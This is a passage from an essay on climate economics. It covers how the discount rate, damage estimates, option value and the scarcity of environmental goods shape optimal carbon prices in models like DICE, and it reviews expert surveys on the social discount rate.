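These replies remove the infinity but leave much of the worry. Fisher and Le (2014), in *Reflections on Climate Policy*, cite research finding that warming of 12 °C would make the regions where most people now live too hot for the human body to cool itself. Weitzman had also pointed out in 2009 that a limit on temperature does not limit losses, since nobody knows what such warming would do to an economy. The wars and depressions in Nordhaus's data are a doubtful guide, because other countries could still trade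 and send aid. The replies therefore do not refute Weitzman's more modest conclusion that the case for cutting emissions can depend heavily on the worst outcomes, which economists know least about.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that fat tails need not make people willing to pay much to avoid a climate catastrophe. He added that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes. In Fisher and Le's account of his argument, people might give up 10% of output to avoid a climate disaster and similar shares to avoid a pandemic, a nuclear attack and so on, until the total reached 60 or 70%, which no society would pay.

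Fisher and Le answer that prevention can cost less than people would be willing to pay for it. They estimate that holding carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million would cost 1–2% of world output, and they expect extra protection against the other disasters to cost less. Their climate figure is optimistic for later decades, because the estimates they collect from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for a comparable target rise from 1.7% in 2050 to 3.8% in 2100.

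### When cutting emissions is insurance

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not model policy. If nothing could stop an asteroid, the terrible consequences of its impact would not justify spending money on trying. The value of emissions cuts depends on how much they improve bad outcomes and on whether their benefits arrive when people are rich or poor.

Suppose that people in a century will consume either twice as much as today or half as much, with equal odds. If η is 2, then before any discount for δ, an extra dollar is worth a quarter of a dollar today in the rich future and four dollars in the poor one. Three measures might each pay $500 on average. One that pays $1,000 only in the rich future is worth $125 today, one that pays $500 in both is worth about $1,060, and one that pays $1,000 only in the poor future is worth $2,000. The last is insurance and should be discounted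 at a lower rate than a safe investment, while the first should be discounted at a higher rate.

Emissions cuts could bring the largest benefits in rich futures or in poor ones. In most models damage is a percentage of output, so a richer world has more to lose, and cuts bring the largest benefits when people can best afford the damage. Van der Ploeg finds that this raises the discount rate, and that the increase disappears if damage is unrelated to the state of the economy. If the main uncertainty is instead about how sensitive the climate is, or how badly warming hurts the economy, the poor futures are the ones that climate change made poor, so cuts bring the largest benefits when people are poorest and need them most.

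Descriptivists also have to answer this question. The adjustment in van der Ploeg's formula is small, about a quarter of a percentage point with an η of 2 and the growth uncertainty given earlier. But real markets pay a much larger premium for bearing risk, as the gap between Cline's 1% return on Treasury bills and Nordhaus's 6% return on capital shows. If emissions cuts are insurance, even 1% is too high a rate for discounting their benefits. Nordhaus's case for using 6% assumes that uncertainty about growth matters more than uncertainty about the climate.

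### Goods that become scarcer

Most climate models treat everything people value as one good, so enough extra cars or phones can make up for any loss of forest. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, object that growth is uneven. Factories can make more phones every year, but the supply of clean water or wild species stays the same or shrinks. As manufactured goods become plentiful, people will give up more of them to keep what nature provides. For example, losing 1% of the world's harvest would cost fairly little, but losing half would cost far more than 50 times as much, because the price of the remaining food would rise sharply.

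Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, worked out how fast such prices should rise. Let C be ordinary consumption and E the quantity of an environmental good. In their model, the value of one more unit of E, measured in ordinary goods, is proportional to

(C ÷ E)^(1/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people replace one good with the other. If the relative price of E rises by 1%, people buy σ% less of it relative to other goods. The ratio C ÷ E grows at the difference between the growth rates of C and E, so the relative price of E rises each year by that difference divided by σ. An analyst who values future losses at today's prices has to subtract this increase from the discount rate:

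effective rate = r − (growth of C − growth of E) ÷ σ

For example, if r is 5%, σ is 0.5 and consumption grows 2 percentage points faster than the environmental good, the good's relative price rises by 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4% a year. The effective rate is then 5 − 4 = 1%, though this result depends heavily on σ.

| σ | Yearly price rise | Effective rate | Present value of a $1,000 loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
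| 0.25 | 8% | −3% | about $21,000 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1% | $370 |
| 1 | 2% | 3% | $52 |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | $20 |
| no price rise | 0% | 5% | $8 |

The growth that raises the discount rate through ηg also makes nature relatively scarcer. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for Posterity*, conclude that the greater wealth of future generations may therefore strengthen the case for preserving the environment. Scarcity raises the relative price of the environment and can also change r, though usually by less. In one of Hoel and Sterner's examples, consumption grows at 2.5% a year, the environment stays constant and σ is 0.5. The ordinary Ramsey rate is 4.75%. Scarcity raises it to an average of 5.12% over a century, but the environmental price rises by 5% a year, so the effective rate is 0.12%.

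Sterner and Persson put this into DICE. They assumed that people get 10% of their welfare from environmental goods, set σ at 0.5, and doubled the model's damage to include non-market harm. With Nordhaus's δ, which started at 3%, and no price effect, the best policy let carbon dioxide pass 600 parts per million by 2100, and warming eventually exceeded 3.5 °C. Adding the price effect, with the same δ, lowered the concentration to about 450 parts per million and warming to just over 2 °C. Stern's δ without the price effect gave almost the same outcome.

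The experiment shows that gradualist advice depended on how modellers treated nature as well as on the discount rate. The price effect produces smaller emissions cuts than Stern's δ at first and larger ones later, when the environment has become scarcer. It therefore supports deep cuts more strongly than immediate ones.

When Sterner and Persson raised σ to 1, the effect on policy almost vanished, even though the formula still gives a price rise. This is because DICE already expresses damage as a share of output, so the dollar value of damage grows with the economy, just as it would if σ were 1. Only goods that are harder to replace than σ = 1 implies add to the model's usual result.

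Nobody has a good estimate of σ for nature as a whole. Sterner and Persson argue that an average would be misleading because the goods that are hardest to replace take up a growing share of total value. Heal makes a similar point about water, air and basic food, for which people near subsistence have no substitute. But a flooded road or a higher air-conditioning bill is an ordinary cost, and an analyst should discount it at the ordinary rate.

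Later estimates of the effect are smaller. Drupp and Hänsel (2018), in *Relative Prices and Climate Policy*, also added relative prices to DICE. In the version published in 2021, the central case raised the social cost of carbon by a little over 50%, about as much as lowering δ by 0.6 percentage points would. That is less than half the gap between Nordhaus's 1.5% and Stern's 0.1%.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

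In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, showed that a government should be more reluctant to do something irreversible if it expects to learn more later. Suppose a government can dam a valley now for a net gain of $70 million. If left alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth $120 million or nothing, and the government will find out which in ten years. The undammed valley's expected value is $60 million, so a simple comparison favours the dam.

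The government can wait, however, and then keep the valley if it proves valuable or build the dam if it does not. Even if the delay reduces the dam's present value to $60 million, waiting is worth $90 million on average. The extra $20 million is the *option value* of leaving the valley alone for now.

Like the dam, emissions can cause losses that are hard or impossible to undo, because nobody can bring back an extinct species or quickly refreeze an ice sheet. A government that cuts emissions early keeps the option of a cooler climate in case warming turns out worse than expected.

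The same reasoning can also favour delay. A country that builds a new energy system cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, so it might do better to wait for more evidence. Fisher and Le cite several simulations, published between 1996 and 2007 and including one Fisher co-wrote, in which this second irreversibility outweighs the first and the best policy is to cut emissions less now.

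Fisher and Le now think these models wrongly equate the decades a power plant lasts with the centuries or millennia over which its emissions have effects. The models also treat the choice as a single decision about a whole new energy system, whereas governments and companies decide plant by plant and can change course within a few years. A coal plant is as hard to undo as a wind farm, so a country that keeps building coal plants while it waits for evidence is also making investments that are hard to reverse.

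Waiting for evidence helps only if people can still act on it when it comes. Weitzman noted in 2009 that it might come too late, because warming lags far behind emissions. By the time scientists had confirmed that the climate was very sensitive to greenhouse gases, much of the warming would already be unavoidable. This weakens his advice from two years earlier to cut emissions gradually while studying the possible disasters.

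Option value still depends on the discount rate. If a loss stays the same every year forever, the years after the first century make up 25% of its present value at Stern's 1.4% but only 0.5% at Nordhaus's 5.5%. At the higher rate, it matters little whether the damage lasts one century or ten, unless the losses grow over time or involve goods that become scarcer.

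## Model experiments: how far the discount rate alone moves the carbon price

In 2007 Nordhaus put Stern's values of δ and η into his DICE model, and the optimal carbon price for 2015 rose tenfold. This is the clearest evidence for the first claim in the discounting explanation, that high discount rates lead to gradualist advice. Later experiments confirm that the starting price depends heavily on the discount rate. But modellers have also found that deep emissions cuts should come earlier when they raise the damage estimates or treat risk differently, so other assumptions also helped keep early prices low.

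### How DICE finds the best path

DICE treats the world as one economy that makes one good. The 2023 version, which Barrage and Nordhaus describe, moves forward from 2020 in steps of five years. Output in each step, after climate losses and the cost of cutting emissions, is

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity, and γ measures how much capital contributes. Ω is the share of output lost to warming, which is about 0.34% times the square of the temperature rise in degrees. Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, which rises with μ, the fraction of emissions avoided.

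The program finds the best path by trial and improvement:

1. It picks a trial path, which consists of a savings rate and a value of μ for every period.
2. It calculates how much the economy produces and emits on that path.
3. Its climate equations convert the emissions into carbon dioxide in the air, then into warming, and then into lost output.
4. It subtracts the losses, the cost of the cuts and the savings. What remains is consumption, which it converts into welfare using η and adds up over all periods, with a discount on later welfare.
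5. It adjusts the path and repeats the calculation until no adjustment raises the total.

On the best path, the cost of avoiding one more ton of emissions equals the present value of the damage that ton would do. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* explains that this holds in every period. If avoiding the ton cost less than the damage, it would be worth cutting more. The optimal carbon price is the value at which the two are equal.

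The model also has perfect foresight. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* notes that savings and emissions cuts in the model take full account of future clean energy costs and the harm from warming. Because the future is already known, the model includes no insurance against risk and no waiting for new information.

### Why the path is a ramp

The optimal price rises over time partly because most of the damage comes late. In DICE-2023, warming from 1.2 °C to 1.3 °C costs about 0.09% of output, while warming from 3.0 °C to 3.1 °C costs 0.21% of a much larger output. A ton emitted today adds to the damage in that hotter and richer world, but 80 years of discounting makes the present value of that damage small. A ton emitted in 2100 adds to the same damage with little delay, so much less of its value is discounted away.

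Waiting also makes the cuts cheaper. Eliminating net emissions would cost 11% of world output in 2020 but only 2.7% in 2100. Technology in DICE improves at a fixed pace whatever governments do, so a country that delays gets cheaper clean energy without having helped to develop it. The falling cost would favour later cuts even at a low discount rate. Meanwhile, money that people don't spend on early cuts can earn the market return in other investments.

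On the optimal path in DICE-2023, the world avoids 5% of its emissions in 2020, 39% in 2050 and 84% in 2100. The social cost of carbon rises from $50 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 to $125 in 2050. With a constant discount rate of 2%, the same model gives a social cost of carbon that also rises but starts much higher, at $176 in 2020, and reaches $302 in 2050. Gradualist advice comes from the low starting price, so the starting price is the most important number to compare when the assumptions change.

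### Nordhaus's three runs

Nordhaus's 2007 reply to Stern reported three runs of the version of DICE he was then using.

| | δ | η | r if growth is 2% | Price in 2015, per ton of carbon | Price in 2015, per ton of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: Nordhaus's parameters | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $35 | $9.50 |
| Run 2: Stern's parameters | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $360 | $98 |
| Run 3: Stern's δ with a higher η | 0.1% | 3 | 6.1% | $36 | $9.80 |

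Run 1 produces the ramp, with a price that rises from $35 per ton of carbon in 2015 to $85 in 2050 (about $23 per ton of carbon dioxide) and $206 in 2100 (about $56). Emissions cuts grow from 14% to 25% to 43% over the same dates. In Run 2, the cut is 53% in 2015, which is more than the Run 1 cut in 2100.

Run 3 keeps Stern's near-zero δ, so it gives future generations almost the same weight as Run 2 does. Yet its carbon price is a tenth of Run 2's and almost identical to Nordhaus's, because its η of 3 raises r to about the market return. Runs 1 and 3 have the same discount rate when consumption grows at 1.4% a year, and their rates differ by at most 0.6 percentage points for any growth rate between 0.8% and 2%. δ therefore affects the carbon price only through r. A modeller can recommend the ramp with Stern's δ, just as Sterner and Persson obtained deep cuts with Nordhaus's δ.

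If growth fell to zero, the two runs would diverge, because r would be 1.5% with Nordhaus's parameters and 0.1% with those of Run 3. Run 3 matches the ramp only because DICE assumes that people keep getting richer.

Using Stern's parameters in Run 2 raises the carbon price and also changes the economy, because δ and η determine how much people save in DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus note that their own runs with low discount rates have *higher* emissions in the early years, since people save more and the economy grows larger.

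Chris Hope, a Cambridge researcher, repeated the test in PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), the model that Stern's team had used. Switching from conventional discounting to Stern's raised the price from $43 to $364 per ton of carbon, or from about $12 to $99 per ton of carbon dioxide. In both models, conventional discounting gives a price close to Nordhaus's and Stern's discounting gives one close to Stern's, so most of the gap between their prices came from the discount rate rather than from their choice of model.

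### A wider range of rates

In *Climate Change*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Nordhaus (2019) held the discount rate constant at each of six values. The costs below are in 2018 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

| Discount rate | 2015 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $970 | $917 | $665 |
| 1% | $497 | $614 | $657 |
| 2% | $219 | $349 | $544 |
| 3% | $93 | $179 | $361 |
| 4% | $44 | $93 | $207 |
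| 5% | $23 | $55 | $126 |

The highest cost is 42 times the lowest in 2015, but about five times the lowest in 2100. The discount rate therefore affects what governments should do now much more than what they should do at the end of the century. It also affects whether the cost rises or falls over time. At 5%, the cost in 2100 is more than five times the cost in 2015, while at 0.1% it falls by almost a third. With hardly any discounting, damage a century away counts nearly in full today, so most of the reason for a rising price disappears.

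Nordhaus concluded that discounting is "perhaps the most important conceptual issue facing current climate policy", though a few years earlier he had seemed to think the opposite. The economist Paul Krugman, reviewing Nordhaus's book *The Climate Casino* in The New York Review of Books in 2013, reported that Nordhaus had found, to his own surprise, that the discount rate was "something of a red herring". According to Krugman, it made little difference to the best policy and only slightly changed how much warming to allow eventually.

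The two statements conflict less if the earlier one is mainly about the final temperature. In DICE-2023, the best path allows 2.6 °C of warming by 2100, while a 2 °C limit passes the cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 2%. The temperatures differ by only 0.6 °C, but the cost of a ton of emissions in 2020 is $50 in the first case and $176 in the second. The discount rate matters a great deal for decisions in the early decades, which are the ones the discounting explanation concerns.

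The best policy in Nordhaus's book also depended on cooperation. It held warming to 2.3 °C if every country took part and designed its policies well, but the best target rose to perhaps 4 °C if some major countries stayed out or wasted money on badly designed measures. In that version of the model, poor cooperation raised the recommended target more than discounting did.

### How Nordhaus's own price rose

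Howes, Jotzo and Wyrwoll (2011), in *Nordhaus, Stern, and Garnaut*, trace the ramp back to a 2000 book by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The book's optimal price started at $2.40 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2005 prices. Under that policy, emissions doubled over the century and ended only 11% lower than with no policy, while warming eventually peaked at 4.4 °C instead of 4.6 °C.

Howes and colleagues think a main reason for such mild advice was that the early models treated climate change as a small economic problem. In the 2000 model, 3.9 °C of warming cost only about 3.5% of world output. Other economists got similar results. In a 1995 study by Alan Manne and Richard Richels, the best policy lowered carbon dioxide in 2100 from about 800 parts per million to about 750.

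Nordhaus's price has risen a good deal since then. Aldy and Stavins (2020), in *Rolling the Dice in the Corridors of Power*, report that his estimate for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 rose from $14 in 2008 to $23 in 2014 and about $35 in 2017, all in 2018 dollars. He continued to match the discount rate to market returns, using about 5.5% in 2007 and about 5% in the Nobel lecture. Judging by the Nobel table, lowering the rate by half a percentage point would raise the price by roughly 40%, but his estimate rose by 150%, so most of the increase probably came from other revisions to the model.

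The Nobel lecture tested one of those other assumptions by multiplying the model's damage by 3.5. The optimal price for 2015 rose from $36 to $91, about the same as the cost at a constant discount rate of 3%, but the optimal path still allowed 3 °C of warming by 2100. In DICE-2023, tripling the damage raises the 2020 figure from $50 to $124. Raising the damage estimate can therefore have much of the same effect as lowering the discount rate, but the increase must be large to match a change of one or two percentage points in the rate.

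### Updating DICE

When Nordhaus won the Nobel prize in 2018, the best path in his DICE model allowed 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, although governments had agreed in Paris to stay well below 2 °C. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues revised the model one part at a time to explain the difference.

The first corrections were to the climate equations in Nordhaus's model. He had fitted the carbon cycle to a world with high emissions, in which oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each ton of carbon dioxide. This made low temperature targets look harder to reach than they are. Temperatures in the model also rose too slowly in the first decades after an increase in carbon dioxide and too quickly after that. Correcting both problems lowered the optimal temperature by about 0.5 °C.

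The team then raised the estimated damage from 3 °C of warming from 2.1% of output to 6.7%, following a statistical review of published estimates, and replaced Nordhaus's discounting with the median view of 173 experts. These two changes lowered the optimal warming by about another 1 °C. With all the updates, it fell between 1.5 °C and 2 °C, and the optimal carbon price rose quickly past $100 per ton of carbon dioxide. According to Hänsel and colleagues, Nordhaus accepted that the higher damage estimate lowers the optimal temperature by about 1 °C, which suggests that the damage estimate accounts for much of the change.

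The Environmental Defense Fund's *How Climate Economics supports the Paris agreement temperature targets* gives a more direct test. The Fund is an American campaign group, and one of the study's co-authors is among its contributing economists. The other updates double the carbon price for 2020 even with Nordhaus's discounting left in place. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* likewise found support for the Paris target in the 2013 version of DICE after raising the damage estimates. An economist who rejected Stern's ethics entirely could therefore have recommended considerably more than the ramp by correcting the climate science and accepting higher damage estimates.

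### The present version of DICE

DICE-2023 includes some of these corrections. In its new carbon cycle, natural sinks absorb a smaller share of emissions as total emissions grow. Its damage estimate for 3 °C of warming combines a 1.6% loss of output from published studies, 1% for tipping points such as melting ice sheets, and 0.5% for effects those studies omit.

The model also sets the discount rate in a new way. Barrage and Nordhaus start with a safe return of 2% and add a premium for risk. Risky investments in the economy as a whole earn 5 percentage points more than safe ones, and the authors assume that emissions cuts carry half as much of this risk. The near-term rate is therefore

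2% + 0.5 × 5% = 4.5%

The 0.5 is the *climate beta*, which measures how closely the payoff from emissions cuts follows the economy. If it were zero, the near-term rate would be 2%. A constant 2% rate gives a cost of $176 for 2020 instead of $50. If emissions cuts are insurance, the beta should be below zero. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that estimates of the beta have a "thin empirical basis". Much of the old disagreement about the discount rate now depends on this uncertain number, which has nothing to do with the moral standing of future people.

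At any given discount rate, DICE-2023 gives estimates close to those of other recent models. For a ton emitted in 2020, it estimates a cost of $87 at a 3% rate, compared with $80 from Rennert and colleagues, and $176 at 2%, compared with their $185. Rennert and colleagues compare their $185 with the $51 that the American government was using at the time, based on a 3% rate. Their improvements to the science and economics raised the cost by a little over half, to $80, at the same 3% rate. Lowering the rate to 2% then more than doubled it.

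Even with Nordhaus's discounting, a more ambitious policy than the ramp costs little extra. Compared with current policies, the best path in DICE-2023 adds about $120 trillion to the present value of world consumption. Holding warming to 2 °C adds $107 trillion, so choosing the stricter limit would give up about a tenth of the gain. Barrage and Nordhaus attribute the small difference to the policies' similar emissions paths and to the fact that welfare changes little near the optimum. Both figures assume that every country adopts the same carbon price.

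### A price that starts high and falls

In most climate models, η measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike differences in consumption over time. So a modeller who raises η because people fear disasters also raises the discount rate, which can lower the carbon price.

Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, used a method from finance called Epstein–Zin preferences. It has separate numbers for aversion to risk and aversion to uneven consumption over time, instead of one number for both. In their model, greater aversion to risk raises the carbon price. The best price starts above $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, when people know least about how bad climate change will be. It is expected to fall as the uncertainty shrinks, which makes insurance against severe damage less valuable, and as better technology makes emissions cuts cheaper.

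van Wijnbergen, Ploeg and Olijslager, in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, disagree that the price should fall. They argue that damage grows in proportion to the economy, which pushes the carbon price up at the same rate, and that learning about the damage only slows the increase. If carbon capture becomes available, the price does eventually fall, but not for more than two centuries.

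Their objection concerns the direction of the price after the start and gives no reason for the price to start low. A price that began above $100 and then rose would require even more of governments than one that began there and fell. *Declining CO₂ price paths* uses a model that differs from DICE in too many respects to isolate the effect of the discount rate. But it shows that the ramp depends partly on leaving out the insurance value of early cuts, which a model that assumes perfect foresight cannot capture.

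### Larger damage estimates

*A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change* (Bilal and Stock, 2025) describes a 2014 formula that helps show what affects the social cost of carbon besides the discount rate. Under simplifying assumptions, including an η of 1, the social cost rises with people's patience, the size of the economy, the damage from warming, the time carbon dioxide stays in the air, and the amount of warming it causes. The social cost does not depend on the details of how the economy uses energy.

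Of these, estimates of damage have changed the most. In a January 2026 revision of their paper, Bilal and Stock report that a recent survey found a range of $100 to $240 per ton, and that some newer estimates exceed $1,000, including one by Bilal and Diego Känzig. Better measurement has pushed the figures up, mainly because economists now count more kinds of harm and allow for losses that persist.

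The social cost of carbon depends heavily on whether heat lowers the *level* of output or its *growth*. If 1 °C of lasting warming lowers the level by 1%, output is still 1% lower a century later. If the same warming instead takes 0.1 percentage points off growth each year, output is almost 10% lower after a century, and the gap keeps widening. Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz compared the two assumptions in 2015 and got $33 per ton with level effects and $220 with growth effects. That difference is larger than the effect of lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% in DICE-2023.

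The data cannot show which assumption is right. Economists have only a few decades of observations but need to know what happens over a century or more, so any estimate of the long-run effect depends on an assumption about whether and how the short-run effect continues. Both the very high figures and the low ones, which often assume that the effect stops, therefore deserve caution.

Deep cuts can be justified without relying on the highest estimates. In *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta built damage estimates from studies of physical impacts and ran them through several models. They estimated a loss of 10–12% of output by 2100 with 3 °C of warming, compared with 3.1% in DICE-2023. With central values for damage and discounting, the best policy keeps warming below 2 °C.

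A high discount rate would still lower these prices considerably. In DICE-2023, raising the rate from 2% to 5% divides the social cost of carbon by 5.5. If the same factor applied to an estimate of $1,000 at 2%, the price at 5% would be about $180, more than three times the optimal figure in DICE-2023. The reduction would probably be greater, because losses that build up over time come later. Even so, a government that accepted damage estimates this high could keep a market discount rate and have little reason to start slowly.

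### Whether the models are biased in other ways

Stern later came to see the discount rate as only one of several faults in the models. In a 2021 paper with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, he argued that models like DICE systematically overstate the cost of climate action and understate its benefits. Stern and Stiglitz (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures*, give several reasons:

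- The models represent the world, or a large region, by a single average person, which hides the heavy losses of the poor.
- They handle extreme risks badly, since nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to many of the worst outcomes.
- They assume that the economy is efficient apart from the missing price on emissions. In reality, markets also underinvest in research, fail to coordinate electricity grids and ignore the health benefits of cleaner air.
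- They allow too little for new technologies that become cheaper as more people use them.

Stern and Stiglitz would start from an agreed temperature limit and calculate the carbon price needed to meet it. A commission they led in 2017 recommended $50 to $100 per ton by 2030, and they now favour the top of that range because governments have since adopted stricter targets. The Obama administration's estimate of climate damage was about $50 per ton for 2030.

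Nordhaus mainly objects that temperature targets are set without regard to the cost of meeting them. He argues that holding warming to 1.5 °C would do more harm than good if it required deep cuts in living standards in poor countries. In DICE-2023, warming can be held to that limit only if the economy collapses or emissions fall implausibly fast. He also rejects the claim that his damage estimates leave out catastrophes, since they include an allowance for unlikely disasters.

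Some of the simplifications in DICE also make climate action look too cheap. The model assumes that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, and Nordhaus thinks more realistic assumptions might double the cost of cutting emissions. Bilal and Stock add that most questions in macroeconomics involve at least as many uncertain parameters as climate models do. Barrage and Nordhaus defend simple models as a way to make the trade-off between present and future consumption easy to see.

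These replies show that the errors do not all run in the same direction, but they don't address the point about technology. DICE lowers the cost of clean energy on a fixed schedule, so early cuts can never make later ones cheaper. If building wind farms and batteries helps lower their prices, the model misses one of the main benefits of starting early. This kind of assumption can change the best carbon price. Daniel and colleagues cite earlier models in which that price falls over time because research shifts from dirty to clean technology. DICE-2023 still sets the cost of replacing the last fossil fuels at $515 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2050, which Barrage and Nordhaus concede is high compared with some estimates for renewables and carbon capture. A lower cost would justify larger cuts at the same carbon price, whatever the discount rate.

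## Surveys and market data on what the discount rate should be

Nordhaus defended discount rates of about 5% as a description of what investors earn. But only 9% of specialists in a 2014 survey recommended a rate of 4.5% or more. Government bonds have earned less than half that rate over the past century. His rates do match the return on private capital, which is much riskier than government bonds.

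### What specialists recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed economists who had published on social discounting. They found 627 such authors by searching 103 leading journals for articles from 2000 to early 2014. Of these, 185 (30%) answered with numbers. The response rate was 42% counting everyone who replied, including those who only explained why they would not take part.

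Drupp and colleagues asked each economist to imagine advising an international organization on public projects whose effects last for more than a century.

| | Median | Mean | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| Consumption elasticity (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Long-run risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0% to 6% |
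| Social discount rate (r) | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |

The most common δ was zero, and 38% of respondents chose Stern's value of 0.1% or less. Respondents also gave the lowest and highest r they would be comfortable recommending. More respondents (77%) had 2% within their range than any other rate, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Fifty-eight percent would accept Stern's 1.4%, and 31% would accept 4.5%, the long-run rate in Nordhaus's 2008 work.

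In the model from Nordhaus's Nobel lecture, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% raises the social cost of carbon for 2015 more than ninefold. An economist using the typical specialist's rate in that model would therefore have advised a much faster start to cutting emissions.

The comparison is not quite fair to Nordhaus, because his rates include a risk premium, while Drupp and colleagues asked for a risk-free rate to apply to benefits already adjusted for risk. Without the premium, the near-term rate in DICE-2023 would be 2%, the same as the specialists' median. Some respondents who recommended 2% might have accepted the premium, but Drupp and colleagues did not ask about it.

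The survey also came eight years after Stern's review, so it cannot show what economists thought when Nordhaus first recommended the ramp. The best earlier evidence is a survey that Weitzman published in 2001. He asked more than 2,000 economists what interest rate to use for climate policy, and their answers ran from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3% and a mean of 4%. The median was well below Nordhaus's 5.5% and half the 6% that Weitzman, in 2007, guessed most economists would accept. Drupp's team found a lower median in 2014, but they asked different people different questions, so the drop does not prove that economists changed their minds.

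Economists who answered the survey may differ from those who did not. Drupp and colleagues followed up with 60 who had not replied and got rates from 14 of them, with a mean of 2.0%. Europeans were more likely to reply and recommended lower rates, averaging 1.9% compared with 2.6% elsewhere, so the true mean may be slightly higher than the survey's 2.3%. Eleven respondents had served on a panel that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on discounting. Their median rate was 3%, which suggests that the economists closest to government favoured somewhat higher rates than their colleagues.

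Only 36 respondents recommended the rate that their own values of δ, η and g produce in the Ramsey equation. The equation gives 3% for the median respondent, one percentage point above the median recommendation. Part of the gap evidently arose because some specialists accepted the theoretical arguments for a lower rate when natural goods become scarcer or growth is uncertain. Respondents whose written comments mentioned the rising relative price of natural goods recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the others, and those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower.

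### Philosophers and the choice of δ

A survey of economists cannot show that 2% is correct, and economists have no special training in the ethical part of the question. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues therefore put the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting. They reported the results in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* and published the final version in 2023 as *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

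Twenty-nine philosophers replied. Their median rate of pure time preference (δ) was zero, compared with the economists' 0.5%, and they wanted governments to give more weight to justice and less to market returns. Yet their median recommended discount rate (r) was 2.4%, which is higher than Stern's rate and slightly higher than the economists' median of 2%. Both groups' means were about 2.3%. All but one of the philosophers who gave a range found 2% acceptable. Half of the philosophers recommended exactly the interest rate they expected in the long run, compared with 27% of economists.

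This agreement involves very few people, since only 15 philosophers gave any numbers and some questions had just 10 answers. In their written comments, economists mostly suggested technical improvements to the standard method, which adds up discounted welfare, while philosophers mostly proposed replacing it with other ethical approaches. A philosopher who thinks that emitters violate the rights of future people may see no point in naming a percentage.

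Nesje and colleagues also put each group's median views into Hänsel and colleagues' updated version of DICE. Warming stayed within 1.5 °C in 2100, and the social cost of carbon for 2020 was slightly more than $200 per ton of carbon dioxide. Some of this result comes from the updated model's higher damage estimates rather than the discount rate.

### The rates in published models

In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024), Moore, Drupp and colleagues collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The average discount rate in these studies was 3.4%, about a percentage point above the mean in the 2014 survey. Modellers therefore used higher rates than specialists in discounting recommended, and Nordhaus's rates were high even by modellers' standards.

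In 2022 the team wrote to the 176 researchers who had published these estimates. Sixty-eight replied, 48 of them in full. On average, those 48 thought that the published literature put the social cost of carbon at $60 per ton of carbon dioxide and that the best estimate was $142. They attributed $9 of the $82 gap to pure time preference and $4 to η, so in their opinion discounting explains only about a sixth of the underestimate. They attributed $16 to the damage equations, $13 to natural goods that are hard to replace, and most of the rest to other features that models leave out, such as tipping points.

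These are guesses, and the authors misjudged the literature they were correcting. The actual mean of the published estimates is $132, well above the median of $39, because a few studies report very high costs. Moore and colleagues also found that discounting explains 25% of the explained variation between published estimates, more than any other factor. Discounting can matter this much even when the average rate is only a little too high, because estimates will differ widely if some modellers use 1% and others 5%.

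*Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) examined a database of 515 studies and found that nearly half of the recent ones report results for only one discount rate, so they don't show readers how much the rate matters.

### How patient the public is

In appealing to the market, Nordhaus was partly appealing to ordinary people's choices. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used a survey of 79,273 people in 76 countries to examine what those choices imply. Interviewers asked respondents how willing they were to give up something today to gain more later, and offered them a series of hypothetical choices between today and a year from now. They also asked similar questions to measure attitudes to risk. Dong and colleagues converted each person's answers into a δ and an η, then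 ran a climate model once for every person.

The individual costs average $30.50 per ton of carbon, or about $8.30 per ton of carbon dioxide. If the model instead uses the average δ and η, the cost is $5.40 per ton of carbon, or about $1.50 per ton of carbon dioxide. The first figure is 5.6 times the second, although both come from the same people and the same model.

The difference arises because a discount rate below the average raises the cost by much more than a rate equally far above the average lowers it. Suppose a ton of emissions does $1 of damage every year forever. The present value of that damage is $1 ÷ r, so someone who discounts at 1% puts the cost at $100, and someone who discounts at 9% puts it at $11. Their costs average about $56, but their average rate of 5% gives a cost of $20. A high rate can't lower the average cost very far, because the cost cannot fall below zero,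 but a rate close to zero can raise it almost without limit.

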